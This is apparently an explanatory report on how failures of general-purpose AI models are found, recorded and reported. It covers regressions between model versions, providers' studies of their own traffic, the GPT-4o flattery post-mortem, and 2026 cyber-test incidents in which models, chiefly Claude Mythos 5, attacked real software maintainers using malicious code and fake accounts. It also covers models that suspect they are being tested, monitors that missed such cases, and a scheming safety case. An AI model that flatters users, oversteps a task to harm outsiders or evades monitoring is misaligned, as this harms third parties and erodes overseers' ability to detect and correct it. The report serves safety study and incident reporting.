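In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the damage is broad but uneven. They compared a model's internal signals before and after narrow training. The changes on the training examples overlapped considerably with the changes on unrelated test questions, which may help explain how the damage spreads. They also tried different training schedules, but found no good way to teach the model the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

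More usefully for a catalogue, the internal signals that a question produced in the model before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to identify the questions most likely to reveal a side effect and test those first. Outside users could not do this without access to those signals.

These experiments trained models on bad examples, so they do not measure how often ordinary repairs go wrong. The Malay version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested is closer to an ordinary repair. It invented less text but left out more real speech. Such a side effect is easier to anticipate than hostile answers from a model trained to write insecure code.

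A new version of a model can also lose abilities even when no single repair caused the loss. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for questions that an old version answered correctly and its replacement got wrong. They compared pairs of versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the test's correct answer, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

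On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the pair of versions compared, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. Each update broke at least 8% of the old successes. The models were small, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, so larger models in normal use may lose less. Each version also answered each question only once, and some of the losses might disappear with a slight change of wording.

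A catalogue of an old version's errors can miss many of a new version's errors, even when the new version is better overall. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 850 (invented figures). If the new version gets 8% of those 800 wrong, that makes 64 new errors. Its other 86 errors are on questions the old version also got wrong. A complete record of the old version's errors would therefore miss 43% of the new version's. Some of the 64 new errors may still have familiar causes, so the old countermeasures could catch them.

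Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which answers an update would break. The new version's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text often helped. No signal worked best for every task and every update, and combining several signals rarely beat the best one. The old version's low confidence did not fully explain the broken answers, so engineers cannot find them all by retesting only the questions it answered with low confidence.

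As a demonstration, the researchers also sent the riskiest questions back to the old version. A provider could do this if it kept the old version running. Customers of a closed model usually cannot see the signals the method needs, so they still have to rely on regression tests and spot checks.

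## What providers and public bodies record about general models in use

A customer can write regression tests only for failures it knows about. To learn about others, it depends on model providers, which handle millions of conversations a day, and on public bodies that investigate incidents or collect reports of them.

### How providers study their own traffic

Many of the conversations people have with a provider's models are private, and there are too many for staff to read. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a tool that uses a language model to read them. The model writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out private details. Other software groups summaries with similar meanings and counts the conversations in each group. The model then gives each group a title and sorts the groups under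 broader headings. Clio drops any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts, since a small group could identify someone.

Clio measures how much of a model's use goes to each kind of task. In a million conversations with Claude, web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, and education more than 7%. These percentages are the shares $p_i$ in the formula for a system's overall error rate. Clio does not supply the error rates $e_i$, because a conversation about a faulty program often ends without showing whether the repaired version worked.

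Clio revealed that Anthropic's safety filters sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs. It also exposed a network of accounts that used similar requests to produce spam for search engines, though each conversation would have appeared to follow the rules if checked on its own.

However, because the privacy rule drops small groups, it removes failures that have happened only once, and the Good-Turing estimate depends on those failures. The million conversations also came from the consumer versions of Claude, so they provide little information about specialised business products such as AI scribes.

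OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how the company tests new models on past ChatGPT conversations. Researchers remove details that could identify the user, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. Another model then grades that reply for faults such as deception. This lets OpenAI estimate how a model will behave in realistic situations before releasing it.

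Replaying conversations exposed an unfamiliar fault in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes opened its web browser to do a sum, then behaved as if it had looked something up. OpenAI traced this to a training bug that rewarded the model for using the browser even when it didn't need to. But replayed conversations cannot reveal failures on tasks people have not yet invented. The grader is also given only the conversation, so it cannot detect whether someone followed a piece of advice and came to harm.

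### Two post-mortems from 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

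The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

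Customers' feedback helped cause the error here, because people tend to approve of answers that please them. A provider that learns from such feedback can make a failure more common while recording that users are satisfied. In card fraud, by contrast, a customer's complaint usually points to a real error.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year.

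| Fault | Symptom | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, from 5 August | Worse answers, often for the same users | Software sent requests to servers set up for very long texts | Corrected routing |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and mistakes in code | A wrong setting on some servers | A new release test for unexpected characters |
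| Faulty word selection, from 25 August | The most likely next word sometimes went missing | A compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden | An exact method of selection in place of a faster, approximate one |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and at the peak 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. If the model answered 60% of misrouted requests correctly instead of 80% (invented figures), average accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, too little for most tests to detect, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted.

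Anthropic's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the cause. The three faults produced different symptoms at the same time, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

All three faults were in the software and servers around Claude, so retraining the model would not have fixed them. The garbled recordings that reached Gemini in the age-estimation study also came from a fault outside the model.

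### A search that missed an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected the models to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident from January.

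Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few operators of narrow systems could have searched their records on this scale. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic knew what to look for only because it had already found the others.

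Some failures appear only after long use. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though Anthropic did not consider them a significant safety risk.

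### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5. These were 21% of its 43 runs, compared with about 1% of the other models' runs.

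In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, and not told them to avoid the internet. Those conditions made the incident possible, but they do not explain why the model attacked an outside project.

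Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as characters in the exercise. If this was a mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. On long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added facts, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated tools and no internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

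After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even after 16 added facts, it still carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true share could be from about 3% to 31%. The model might also obey instructions more reliably if they came from the user or operator, as they normally do, rather than from a summary.

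Lack of information was therefore not the main cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", accepting whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. It gave invalid arguments more often than any other model tested. Anthropic analysed separate incidents of its own and also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

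The deeper cause may be training that rewards finishing tasks, or training in good conduct that works better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. The evidence for either is indirect, because the researchers did not have details of how Anthropic had trained the model. The replays do show that asking a model whether an action is harmful is a poor test of whether it will take that action. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

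The researchers then built 100 simulated security challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
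| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome the obstacles. The behaviour also occurred in models from two companies, so one maker's incident gave others something to test for, and they could do so quickly. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test based on the summer's incidents. The institute ran it on OpenAI's new model before OpenAI released the model publicly, and published the result two months after discovering its own incident.

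It is harder to tell whether later models have improved. The newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the drop in attacks. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real, because in 89% of runs it concluded that its tools were returning made-up results.

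Engineers could trust regression tests of a speech recogniser because it cannot distinguish a test from a real phone call. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models increasingly can distinguish tests from real use, which weakens one of the main ways to check that an old failure has not returned. OpenAI replays conversations partly to avoid this problem by making tests resemble ordinary use.

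Monitoring has a similar weakness. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Searching old transcripts with another model may miss such cases for the same reason. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had nevertheless scanned about 40,000 of its earlier test transcripts and was building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

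### Shared records and legal duties

Most failures of general-purpose models become public, if at all, through the press. McGregor's AI Incident Database collects these press reports. A typical entry briefly describes the incident and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever was harmed.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares this and similar databases with reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. It finds that the AI databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. Companies contribute little, and most of the AI Incident Database's main contributors come from civil society.

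The difference is clear when an entry is set beside an American vehicle-crash report and AISI's account of the July incident:

| Information | Vehicle-crash report | Typical AI Incident Database entry | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Asks for the software version, though the public copy may omit it | Only if a press report mentions it | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Task | Type of road, speed and manoeuvre | Brief description | One cybersecurity challenge |
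| Number of uses | No miles driven with the system on | No | 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5 |
| Cause | Describes events, but need not establish a cause | What reporters or victims allege | Partly established through replays |

Neither public reporting system provides enough data to calculate a failure rate. AISI could calculate one because the incident happened during a test it had repeated many times. In ordinary use, often only the provider knows how many times people have used a model for similar work.

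Wei and Heim found that four jurisdictions had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China requires companies to report illegal content and to give users a way to report problems.

In the EU, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce the duty a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. Companies that follow the code are expected to identify the model, the chain of events and the root cause, so their reports should be more useful than a crash report.

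A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. The July incident would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and it happened during an evaluation. New York passed a law in December 2025 that sets a 72-hour limit and was due to take effect in January 2027.

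These duties apply to severe events, so they will add little to the record of ordinary failures. If an AI scribe left a drug out of a patient's notes and a nurse noticed in time, the scribe's maker would not have to report it under the European or Californian rules. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures look plausible and become part of normal work before anyone recognises them as hazards. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument fits the case of the doctors who commented on fewer than 1% of their AI-written notes.

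Lower thresholds would bring in more reports, but companies may hide their mistakes from an authority that can fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. In American aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential reports from people who work in the industry but does not regulate airlines.

### A safety case without a hazard log

In established industries, engineers use such reports to update a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, consequences and severity. The log is the part of a safety case closest to a catalogue of failure modes. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Scheming on that scale would require both expert stealth and awareness of its own situation,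 and their tests suggested that the model had too little of either.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found descriptions of three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions) but no traceable hazard log. The case also did not define the system, so it was unclear whether "the model" included the tools and memory that Google's staff might connect to it, or how many of the company's roughly 185,000 employees would use it.

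The reviewers saw only published material, so DeepMind may keep such records privately, where outsiders cannot check them. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had relied on the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had intended it as research.

They considered DeepMind's tests moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on the tested tasks, but weak evidence about what it could do in real use. They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. An unreliable model with access to important software could cause similar damage by mistake, but it was unclear whether the safety case covered mistakes.

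Without a hazard log, an incident or near miss has no obvious place in the safety case's argument. Barrett and Bloomfield's group recommends that developers state which events would trigger a new assessment, how reports from use will update the log, and when the safety case will expire. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but no measurable change in a model's abilities would end it sooner.

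Other outside reviews have had limits too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a review for METR that relied solely on an internal Anthropic report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR expected to work under different terms in future.

### Divided knowledge

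Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe that one company built on another company's general-purpose model. The model's provider may see the recorded words and the draft note, unless its contract forbids this, but it does not see the patient. The hospital can find out that a drug is missing from the note, but it may not know that the provider has recently changed the model. The scribe's maker may know little about how the model was trained or how the patient was later treated.

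| Party | What it usually knows | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Versions, server faults, number of uses | Whether an answer was right and what happened next |
| Product maker | Instructions, filters, edits to drafts | Changes inside the model, and later harm |
| Organisation using the product | The facts of the case and the outcome | Whether others have had the same failure |
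| Person affected | The harm | Whether a model was involved, and which one |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a 2025 guide by Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends giving each risk-management task to whoever has much better access to the necessary information. This works for many tasks, such as having the provider look for server faults and the hospital check notes against patients. But neither can calculate alone how often the current model omits a drug from a note, because this requires both the provider's count of uses and the hospital's knowledge of the errors.

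With pesticides, too, farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres may each know only part of what happened in an incident. Wei and Heim describe the reporting systems that American authorities use to combine this information. Some AI developers give users no way to report harm, and existing forms do not always record what went wrong.

Sometimes the affected party has to record a failure itself. In October 2026 AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that this happened during another company's evaluation of AI behaviour, and that the agents did not reach any private data. Epoch knew what happened to its website, but the company running the evaluation was better placed to know what instructions the agents had received. This happened two months after AISI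 published its first account of models leaving the bounds of a test, so publishing that account did not prevent similar failures elsewhere.

Organisations could close part of the gap, without sharing any conversations, by recording the model version in each error report. Suppose a provider replaces a model halfway through the year, hospitals use each version for 500,000 notes, and they find 30 serious omissions (invented figures). Without the version, the hospitals would know only that omissions occurred at least once in every 33,000 notes on average. If they knew that 28 came from the new version and two from the old, they would have strong evidence that the update had made things worse, provided they had checked both sets of notes equally well. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times.
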